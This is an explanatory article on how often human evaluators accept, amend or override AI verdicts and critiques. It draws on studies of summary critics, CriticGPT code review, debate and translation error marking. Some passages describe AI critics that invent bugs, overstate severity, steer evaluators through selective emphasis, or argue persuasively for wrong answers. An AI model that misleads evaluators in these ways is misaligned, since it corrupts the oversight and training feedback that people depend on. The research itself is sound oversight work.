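# How often people overturn an AI's verdict when AI helps them evaluate

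## What counts as overturning an AI's verdict, and how deference is measured

In AI-assisted evaluation, an AI model helps people grade, label or review a piece of work, such as a computer program, a summary, an exam answer or a factual claim. Much of this work now comes from AI models too. The evaluator is the person who gives the final verdict, such as a teacher, a code reviewer or one of the many paid raters AI companies recruit. Those companies use ratings to train a model further (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and to check whether a finished model works as intended.

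Evaluators get help because people miss flaws, especially in work that is long or outside their expertise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, but if a second AI points to a few faulty lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether the fault is real. People also miss flaws for reasons other than length. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

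Deference means adopting the AI's conclusion because the AI gave it, without checking it independently. An evaluator who always defers is exactly as accurate as the AI and adds only cost, a risk that Shah and colleagues raise for raters whom an assistant has "spoon-fed" the answer. Deference can do further harm in training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out that if assisted people reproduce a model's errors, their feedback may reward wrong or unsafe behavior even though it comes from humans. The European AI Act also calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses, which makes little sense if the human simply accepts the AI's verdict. Still, deference is reasonable for someone who cares only about accuracy and knows that the AI is right more often than they are.

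### Four kinds of help

The simplest form of AI help is a finished verdict, such as a grade, label or answer, perhaps with an explanation or confidence score. The evaluator can accept it without further work.

When the AI acts as a critic, it lists supposed flaws, such as a line of code that fails on empty input. This leaves the evaluator more to do, because they have to decide whether each flaw is real and how much it should count. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which such critiques helped people find more faults in summaries and code. A critic can also report faults that don't exist, so a long list doesn't prove the work is bad.

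AI can help more modestly by giving evidence without a conclusion. Someone evaluating a factual claim might get search results and quotations from web pages, but no verdict on whether the claim is true.

The remaining kind is a pair of opposing arguments. In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks one. This method depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend, which is still an open research question. In a consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong, so its help is close to a verdict with a persuasive explanation.

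The choice among these can change the result even when the same AI produces all of them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed fact-checkers different parts of one model's output. Verdicts with reasons misled people where the model was wrong, while quotations alone did not. Real tools also don't always fit into one category. One method that Shi and colleagues tested splits a task into sub-questions and is meant to leave the uncertain ones to the person. On a set of cultural knowledge questions, the AI filled in 96% of the sub-questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

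### Acceptance, amendment and override

An evaluator accepts an AI's verdict if the final verdict matches it, and overrides it if the final verdict contradicts it. Amending falls between the two, with the evaluator keeping part of what the AI prepared and editing, deleting or adding to the rest. Suppose an AI drafts a pass mark and three comments for an essay. A teacher who keeps the mark but deletes one comment has amended the draft, and a teacher who fails the essay has overridden it.

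*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews finer measures for numbers and text. The "weight of advice" is the distance a person moves toward the AI's number, divided by the distance between their first number and the AI's. A teacher who first thinks of 10 points, sees the AI's 14 and settles on 13 has a weight of advice of 0.75. For written drafts, researchers can compute an edit distance, roughly the number of changes that turn the draft into the final text.

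The terms "overturning" and "deference" fit some kinds of AI help better than others. When the AI acts as a critic, the evaluator can override its objections one at a time. When the AI supplies only evidence, the evaluator has no verdict to override, and researchers can at most compare the evaluator's final answer with the one the AI didn't show. In a debate between two AIs, every decision rejects one of them, so counting rejections is pointless, and the useful measure is how often the evaluator picks the wrong side.

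A high acceptance rate does not by itself show deference, because an evaluator and an AI can reach the same answer independently. If an evaluator is right on 80% of yes/no questions and an AI on 90%, with unrelated errors, they will agree on 74% of items (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong) without either having seen the other's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same objection to studies that treat agreement as reliance. Acceptance can also reflect influence without deference, as when an evaluator changes their mind after reading the AI's reasons, checking them and finding them sound.

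The usual remedy for coincidental agreement is to record the person's judgment before showing the AI's verdict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in a way that assumes people can make their own prediction about each item. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that in 20 of them, participants decided, saw the advice and then decided again. With this design, each item falls into one of eight cases.

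| First judgment | AI's verdict | Final verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement from the start |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared mistake from the start |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Good switch to the AI's answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Bad switch to the AI's answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override |
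| Right | Right | Wrong | Both were right, and the person changed anyway |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Both were wrong, and the person found the answer |

The four rows where the person and the AI disagree at first contain most of the information. The share of good switches among cases where only the AI was right measures how often people take correct advice. The share of correct overrides among cases where only the person was right measures how often they reject bad advice. Many studies report a cruder measure, the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. It does not separate good switches from bad ones.

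A low override rate can accompany good results. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI responses on offer. People alone got little more than a third of the questions right, while teams of people and AIs got 81.7% right. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right, so the people were evidently choosing between the AIs with some skill, even though they rarely overruled both.

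A drawback of asking people for a first judgment is that they may then want to defend it. In a conversation with a chatbot, there may also be no clear moment to ask.

### When overriding pays

For yes/no verdicts the whole matter reduces to three numbers. Let *p* be the share of items on which the AI is right. Let *a*₁ be the rate at which people accept its right verdicts, and *a*₀ the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. The assisted evaluator is correct after accepting a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one, so

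assisted accuracy = *p*·*a*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₀).

The AI alone, with nobody checking, has accuracy *p*. Subtracting gives

assisted accuracy − *p* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₀) − *p*(1 − *a*₁).

The first term on the right-hand side is the share of all items on which the evaluator corrects a wrong AI verdict, and the second is the share on which the evaluator overturns a correct one. Their sum is the override rate. Few studies report it, but readers can calculate it if the paper gives accuracy separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. The difference between the terms is positive, meaning the pair beats the AI alone, only if more than half of all overrides are correct.

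The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for evaluators to improve on its verdicts. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and evaluators catch half of its errors. Out of 1,000 items, the AI gets 50 wrong and the evaluators fix 25. To improve accuracy, they must overturn fewer than 25 of the 950 right verdicts, or about 2.6%, which means they must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. If they overturn 5% of the right verdicts, accuracy falls from 95% to 92.75%. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, evaluators who caught half of its errors could overturn up to 21% of its right verdicts before lowering accuracy.

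The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers and that all mistakes are equally bad. With more than two answers, a person can replace one wrong answer with another. Such overrides neither help nor hurt, so the comparison is between overrides that correct a wrong verdict and overrides that replace a right one with a wrong one. If missing an AI's error is ten times as bad as overturning a right verdict, overriding does more good than harm once more than one override in eleven is correct. A reviewer looking for dangerous code might reasonably use that threshold.

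Shi and colleagues use the same two quantities under other names. Their "opportunity" is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, and their "risk" is the share on which the AI is right and the human is wrong. They had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including factual questions and possible cases of deception or unsafe action by AI systems, and took the most common answer among three raters for each item. Without assistance, the raters were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of items, while the model was right and the raters were wrong on 15.5%. Overall, the raters were slightly less accurate than the model, at 62.5% compared with 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the raters or the model would have been right on 78.0% of items.

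*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzes ten datasets in medicine, misinformation detection and other fields, uses a similar formula. Its version adds the person's first judgment and assumes that nobody changes their mind after the AI agrees with them. When the AI disagreed and was right (about 21% of all cases), people adopted its verdict only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right (about 13% of all cases), they kept their answer 80% of the time. These rounded averages imply that people overrode the AI in roughly 24% of all cases and that only about 43% of those overrides were correct, which is below break-even. People in these datasets mostly stuck with their own judgment rather than deferring to the AI, and on average this seems to have caused more errors than it prevented.

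### Where a gain in accuracy comes from

Beating the AI is a hard test, and most studies ask whether assisted people beat unassisted ones. That comparison is worth making, but a gain over the unassisted baseline does not reveal how people achieved it. It helps to split the gain in two. Let *b*₁ be the accuracy of comparable unassisted people on items the AI gets right, and *b*₀ their accuracy on items it gets wrong. Then

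gain = *p*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *a*₀) − *b*₀].

Any improvement from AI help nearly always comes from the items the AI got right, where the gain is *p*(*a*₁ − *b*₁). This gain mixes deference with persuasion by good reasons, because an evaluator who accepts every verdict does well on these items, and so does one who reads the AI's reasons, tests them and is convinced.

Items the AI gets wrong are a better test, because an evaluator who always defers will get all of them wrong too. If assisted people do better on these items than unassisted people, they must have used their own judgment, perhaps helped by useful information that accompanied the wrong verdict. If they do worse, the AI's help has led them to give up answers they would have got right. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse with assistance than without it on items where the AI is wrong, and under-reliance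 as still answering wrongly on items where the AI is right. Only the first definition compares assisted people with unassisted people. Some researchers count every accepted error as over-reliance, including errors the person would have made anyway, which overstates how easily people are misled.

In the data from Shi and colleagues, overall accuracy hides large changes in opposite directions. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it rose by 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong. Weighted by the formula, these changes added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and subtracted about 5.6. The method with sub-questions, which ran on Google's Gemini, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. Improvement on the items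 the AI got right added about 7.3 points, while a fall from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items it got wrong subtracted about 5.3. The two-point overall improvement does not show that people became clearly worse on the items where their judgment was most needed.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the change. They also sorted items by the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the advice a particular rater saw.

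The sharper test, whether accuracy falls on items the AI got wrong, also has weaknesses. A fall shows that the help did harm, but not that the evaluator deferred, because a diligent evaluator can check a clever bad argument and still believe it. A wrong final verdict can also rest on mostly sound evidence, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure. Accurate AIs leave few errors to study. An AI that is right on 95% of 1,000 verdicts leaves only 50 errors, and if people catch half of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 14 percentage points either way. The unassisted baseline must also come from the same items, because the questions an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

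### How often the pair beats the better party

A person and an AI achieve complementarity if they are more accurate together than either is alone. The standard reference on how often this happens is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

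Most of those experiments used older AI systems that picked a label or predicted a number, but the pattern has held with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, yielding 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself.

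In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse on average than the better of the two alone in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do in most grading and labeling (g = −0.27). Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference.

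Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so for every 100 reviews they changed four more of the AI's verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, so for every 100 pictures they changed 17 more verdicts from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the AI.

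## Finding flaws in summaries with AI-written critiques

Much of the later work on AI critics builds on an experiment at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Researchers still cite the result, but with the caveat, repeated in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that critics can invent problems. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced a successor model that reviews computer code.

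As in the example of the lawyer and the long contract, the approach assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

### The experiment

The evaluators were contractors, called labelers, whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each got a passage, a question about one aspect of it (such as "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?") and an answer of up to a paragraph. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. Saunders and colleagues used fairly long passages, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, so that assistance would have a larger effect.

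Every question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Six other labelers then reviewed the answers, two per answer, one with AI help and one without. Reviewers listed as many flaws as they could, marked how severe each was, and rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. They had no time limit.

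The model wrote eight critiques of the answer for the assisted reviewers. Software removed duplicates and sorted the rest by a "helpfulness score", the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find the critique valid and helpful. Reviewers saw the critiques and their scores, and could click a button to copy any critique into their own review and edit it there.

The model had learned to write critiques by imitating people from the same pool of labelers, so it tended to raise objections they might have raised themselves. This probably made its critiques easier to accept.

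### More critiques and lower ratings

Assisted reviewers copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted reviewers found in total. They listed about 50% more critiques overall than unassisted reviewers did, so roughly two thirds of theirs came from the model, and they wrote only about half as many of their own. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they copied and left the rest word for word.

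People also listed more critiques when the model offered more. In an earlier trial, reviewers listed an average of 0.74 critiques per answer without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. Average time per answer hardly changed, at 6.3, 5.8 and 6.3 minutes respectively.

Most of the additional critiques in the main experiment were minor, and most were about something the answer had left out. Assisted reviewers also found more major and critical flaws, and slightly more factual errors. They criticized 78% of the model-written answers and gave them an average rating of 4.9, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unassisted reviewers.

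The lower ratings could mean that assisted reviewers judged better, or that a list of objections made them harsher. The critic had to produce a critique even when an answer was perfect, so it could only push ratings down. In one published example, about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, the unassisted reviewer gave the model's answer 7 out of 7 and found no flaws. The assisted reviewer gave it 5, and the only objection, copied from the critic, was that the answer didn't call the Treasury the finance department of the island's government. The model's own helpfulness score for that critique was 0.17.

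Saunders and colleagues had no independent measure of how good each answer was, so nobody can say whether 5.6 or 4.9 was closer to the truth. They acknowledge that some of the critiques people found with assistance were nit-picky. A critic can also influence an evaluator without saying anything false, by choosing which issues to mention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) raises this concern about AI critiques of scientific papers.

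### The planted flaws

The deliberately misleading answers allow a better test because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Each writer described the planted flaw in advance, then checked whether reviewers had found it and whether the reviewers' other critiques were valid.

Assisted reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted reviewers. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the true improvement could plausibly be from about 4 to 32 points. One misleading answer included the claim that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents crimes by judges, which was not in the passage. The unassisted reviewer complained only about missing details, while the assisted reviewer copied a critique that identified the false claim.

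The writers judged 71% of the critiques in assisted reviews valid, against 73% in unassisted ones, but assisted reviewers made more critiques. For every 100 misleading answers, assisted reviewers made 96 valid critiques, against 62 from unassisted reviewers. The published figures imply that they also made more invalid ones, about 39 against 23. About two thirds of the additional critiques were therefore valid. The additional critiques are worthwhile overall if missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm.

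Reviewers seem to have filtered the critic's output to some extent, doing better than if they had copied critiques at random. Ten randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix contain 70 model critiques of model-written answers, and labelers marked 39 (56%) as helpful. The comparison with 71% is loose because the answers and judges were different and ten examples is a small sample.

Even with AI critiques, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The published averages don't show whether the critic didn't mention the flaw or the reviewer ignored a correct critique. Only the second would be under-reliance. The critic probably left some flaws out, because Saunders and colleagues found their models were better at recognizing a poor summary than at explaining what was wrong with it.

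Reviewers can also find the same flaw but disagree about how much it matters. The misleading answer to the question about Yafa said that soldiers came for her mother, when they had come for her father. The assisted reviewer copied the critic's correction and marked the error as critical, but still gave the answer 7 out of 7. The unassisted reviewer found the same error and gave the answer 5.

### Critiques that reviewers left unused

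The AI's critiques never included a proposed rating or a verdict on whether an answer was acceptable, so the experiment has no override rate in the ordinary sense, and the gain can't be split by whether the AI was right or wrong. The closest equivalent to an override rate is how often reviewers didn't use a critique.

The validity figures imply that unassisted reviewers listed about 0.85 critiques per misleading answer, and assisted reviewers copied about that many from the model. In the ten appendix examples, an average of seven critiques remained after duplicates were removed. If the main experiment was similar, assisted reviewers copied about one critique in eight.

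Reviewers didn't necessarily reject the seven in eight critiques they left unused. Several critiques often made the same point in different words, and a reviewer needed only one of them. Others were true but trivial, and reviewers may not have read the whole list. Saunders and colleagues released a dataset that includes the critiques each reviewer saw and the ones they used, so other researchers can count the unused ones exactly. In describing the dataset, they mention no record of why reviewers passed over a critique or whether they checked it first.

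Reviewers sometimes copied critiques that the model had scored low, so they were not simply following its scores. A second set of ten published examples, chosen so that every assisted reviewer had used at least one critique, contains 38 copied critiques, seven of which had helpfulness scores below 0.2. However, copying a low-scoring critique doesn't prove that the reviewer checked it.

The study also had no condition in which the critic made deliberately false objections, which would have tested how easily a critic could mislead people. The writers planted flaws in the answers, which tests whether a critic helps people notice real problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that studies of critiques would benefit from material whose errors are already known, which would make both tests easier to run.

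### The comparison task

Saunders and colleagues originally had labelers compare answers with the help of critiques. This task would have been more informative about deference, since each comparison ends in a verdict that can be right or wrong. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the right verdict and tested whether critiques brought a single person's verdict closer to it.

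Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and not statistically significant. Assistance made the comparisons faster, but detecting any effect on accuracy took so much labeling that the team gave up on the task and asked people to list flaws instead.

The evidence that AI critiques improved overall verdicts was therefore weak, although the critiques clearly helped people list more flaws. The test may have somewhat understated their value, because an assisted labeler could be marked wrong for taking into account a real flaw that the critic had pointed out and all five unassisted people had missed.

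When labelers ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. This suggests that judging critiques wasn't much easier than judging summaries, at least in this task, which casts some doubt on the assumption behind the method.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had previously worked with the OpenAI team, thought the experiment was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting. He considered the planted-flaw test the cleanest evidence that the critiques were useful. But he thought they helped only slightly, and he did not think the work had yet shown convincingly that the approach was promising for alignment in practice.

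The task was also easier than the problem it was meant to address. People needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and they could check any critique against the passage. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes a long-run aim of building assistants that people can trust with all of the mental work of evaluation, leaving people only to communicate their preferences. People would then have to defer to the assistants on matters of fact, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could do so safely.

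### Later tests with false objections

Two later experiments come closer to showing what people do when an AI's objections are wrong. In the first, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (*STORYSUMM*, 2024) asked GPT-4 to suggest possible errors in 96 AI-written summaries of short stories. Three freelancers read the suggestions, explained in writing why they agreed or disagreed with each one, and then judged whether the summary was faithful to the story.

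An earlier group of three freelancers, working without AI, had found errors in 35 of the summaries. In 21 of those summaries, the error counted as hard to detect because one of the three had missed it. The group with GPT-4's suggestions flagged 16 of those 21. Three of the researchers, working without AI, flagged 11.

The assisted group also objected much more often to summaries that the earlier group had considered faithful. The published accuracy figures imply that it flagged 36 of these 61 summaries, while the researchers flagged 19. Some of the additional objections were correct because the earlier group had missed real errors, but others were wrong. For one story, GPT-4 suggested three errors, all of them false, and the freelancers rejected two but accepted the third, even though they had to write a reason for each decision.

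In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators who mark errors in machine translations. The translators started with existing marks, which they could keep, change or delete, and could add their own. They did not know whether the existing marks came from themselves, another translator or an AI.

| Source of the existing marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted |
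|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% |
| Another translator | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% |
| An AI system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% |

The ranges cover two language pairs, Chinese to English and English to German. Translators kept fewer than half of the AI's marks unchanged, far fewer than they kept of their own, and added 174 to 202 new marks for every 100 from the AI. Yet keeping a mark took no effort in this study, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to click a button to adopt a critique. The AI's marks also seem to have been useful, since translators who started from them agreed more closely with reviews that people had checked twice than translators who started from nothing, and took slightly less time.

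To test for over-reliance, Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors and mixed these false marks in with real ones from a human translator. Translators working on Chinese to English deleted 82% of the false marks and kept 13% unchanged. Those working on English to German deleted 71% and kept 25% unchanged. The researchers had expected them to keep almost none. A few translators accounted for much of the share kept. One English-to-German translator kept 79% of the false marks, while the median for that language pair was 13.5%. An error mark on a random word should be easier to reject than a plausible but mistaken critique, so these rates probably understate how often a persuasive critic would mislead people.

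## Finding bugs in code with a trained critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in programs that ChatGPT had written. Code suits this kind of experiment because people can often run a program to see whether a supposed bug is real, while judging whether a summary leaves out something important is partly a matter of taste.

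OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to build models similar to CriticGPT into its rating process. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who trained a later code reviewer at the company, wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT was meant for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The CriticGPT experiment is still useful for studying deference, because it recorded what people did with the AI's comments and compared people alone, the critic alone and the two together.

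### Planting the bugs

To train the critic, McAleese and colleagues needed programs with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. The researchers also gave contractors access to an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

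The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from AI models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it identified the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick (a complaint too small to matter) or an invented bug. They also rated its concision and overall quality. Critiques were easier to judge when contractors knew where the bug was. Contractors who compared critiques of unaltered code agreed with each other less often, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

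A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When CriticGPT reviewed a program, software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one based on its reward model score and number of comments. The researchers could adjust how much weight the number of comments received. Longer critiques found more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. At the standard setting, a critique had about four comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code.

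In one published example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flagged that someone could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name, such as "/safedir2". It also flagged that the program opened files only for reading and that it printed error messages, and its critique concluded that all of these issues must be fixed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other issues. A good reviewer would keep the first comment and delete or tone down the rest.

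### A review form that was already filled in

The evaluators came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, usually because it was broken or not in English.

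Assisted contractors opened a review form that already contained the critic's comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. A comment stayed in the review unless the contractor removed it, whereas reviewers in the summary experiment had to copy in each critique they wanted. A kept comment is therefore weak evidence that the contractor checked or agreed with it, while a deleted comment is fairly good evidence that they considered it and didn't want it.

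Contractors often left comments unchanged and often deleted them, but edited them less often and seldom added new ones. McAleese and colleagues plot the average number of each action per critique on a scale marked from zero to two, but don't print the values, so any deletion rate is a rough estimate. If a critique had about four comments, and contractors kept at most about two unchanged and edited fewer than they deleted, they must have deleted between one and two. The deletion rate would then be roughly a quarter to a half.

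In the study by Riley and colleagues, an AI's error marks also stayed in place by default, and translators deleted them at about the same rate as the low end of this range. Contractors clearly did not just submit the form as they found it.

Not every deletion was an override, though, because a contractor might delete a comment that was true but trivial. Contractors therefore probably rejected comments as wrong less often than they deleted them. As with the summaries, they were editing a list of faults and had no overall verdict to overturn.

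### Finding and filtering

Other contractors then compared the reviews side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. Nobody rated their own review, and the raters saw a description of the known bug. Some programs had planted bugs, and others had natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. The natural bugs were generally less severe and easier to find.

| Who wrote the review | How often it covered all the severe problems | How often it contained invented or trivial problems |
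|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Least often | Least often |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more often than the contractor alone | Most often |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as often as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The results suggest that the AI finds the problems and the person filters them. Contractors mainly removed comments that were false or not worth making. They rarely added comments of their own, and together with the critic they covered no more of the severe problems than the critic did alone.

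Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so they seem to have chosen fairly well which comments to delete. If they had deleted a quarter to a half of the comments at random, they would often have removed the one describing the most serious bug. Their reviews would then have covered severe problems much less often than the critic's own, unless several comments described the same bug or the contractors' additions made up for the loss.

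The researchers also varied the length of the critic's reviews, from an average of two comments to five. On natural bugs, a person and the critic together combined thoroughness and restraint better than the critic alone did at any setting. This is a form of complementarity, but its value depends on how much harm an invented bug does compared with a missed one. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for training a model.

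The raters' overall preferences show less benefit from the human filter. When comparing reviews of natural bugs with those by unassisted contractors, raters preferred the critic's reviews 62.8% of the time and the pair's 60.4% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The raters had instructions to favor accurate, concise reviews and mark down nitpicking, so the pair's cleaner reviews should have had an advantage. The published preference rates don't include a direct comparison between the pair and the critic.

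On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. Two years earlier, labelers had found the best critiques from Saunders and colleagues' model substantially less helpful than critiques by people. McAleese and colleagues are confident that some people could have outperformed CriticGPT, and they attribute the contractors' weaker results mostly to shorter reviews. Other reasons were that contractors sometimes didn't know a software library and that some planted bugs were very hard to spot.

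Reviews by contractors working with the critic contained more invented or trivial problems than reviews by contractors working alone, so some contractors must have accepted false or petty comments that they probably would not have written themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make rating mistakes after seeing a bug that the critic invented, but doesn't say how often.

People can also delete correct comments. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says she several times thought a comment from the later reviewer on her own code was wrong, and found that it was right only after investigating for an hour. She adds that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. A contractor with 50 minutes for a whole program could easily make the same mistake and not discover it.

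This difficulty also affects the evidence, because the raters who decided whether a bug was invented came from the same pool as the reviewers. They agreed much more about whether a review had caught the known bug than about whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. The evidence that the pair invented fewer problems is therefore weaker than the evidence that it caught more bugs than people did alone.

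An AI can also reach the right conclusion about a program for bad reasons. For *FindTheFlaws*, programmers examined 648 arguments in which GPT-4 had correctly stated whether a program solved a contest problem, and found faulty reasoning in 323 of them. A reviewer who accepts one of these flawed arguments reaches the right verdict but passes on a false explanation of what is wrong with the code. The contractors could check comments one at a time, which gave them a chance to keep the conclusion and correct the explanation.

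Every program in the main comparison contained a known bug, so the comparison can't show how often the critic's comments would lead people to judge a working program to be buggy. This matters because language models often criticize correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make this tendency worse and lead a model to justify its wrong decisions persuasively.

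### Choosing between two programs

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people reach a correct verdict. They collected pairs of ChatGPT's solutions to hard programming-contest problems. In each pair, one solution had passed the contest's tests and the other had failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which one had passed, and could not run the code. Some saw an AI critique of each solution.

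Accuracy rose slightly with the critiques, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The critic commented on both programs but didn't rank them, so contractors had no AI verdict to adopt. They could benefit only by working out which objections were sound and how serious they were, and the critiques on these problems gave them little help with that.

The researchers suspect that the setup was unfair to the critic. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, whereas the critic had one attempt at finding the bug and was an early version without the later search over 28 candidates. A stronger critic might have helped more. Still, this was the study's most direct test of whether people judged better, and its result matches the result of the earlier comparison task with summaries.

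### A second look at "flawless" answers

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran a more cautious version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate trial without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

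The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had faulted, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. If the critic was any good at picking out bad answers, a second rater would have marked down a larger share of those answers even without seeing the critique. The difference therefore doesn't show that reading a critique made people four times as likely to find a serious problem.

This selection effect could be large. Suppose the critic faulted a quarter of the answers, including every answer an unassisted second rater would have marked down. Unassisted raters would then have marked down 24% of the faulted answers, so the critiques need not have influenced anyone. If the critic faulted half of the answers, selection could account for raters marking down at most 12% of them. McAleese and colleagues don't report the share it faulted. In a fairer test, a second group would have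 rated the faulted answers without seeing the critiques.

Either way, the critic was useful for deciding which answers to check again. When reviewers started with the answers whose critiques scored highest, they were more likely to catch a real problem and less likely to encounter an invented one.

In the other 76% of cases, the critic objected to an answer that the first rater had called "flawless", but the reviewer did not find a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Reviewers who simply deferred to the critic would have marked down far more answers, at least if most of its objections sounded serious. The 76% includes critiques that reviewers thought were correct but minor, so it is an upper limit on the override rate.

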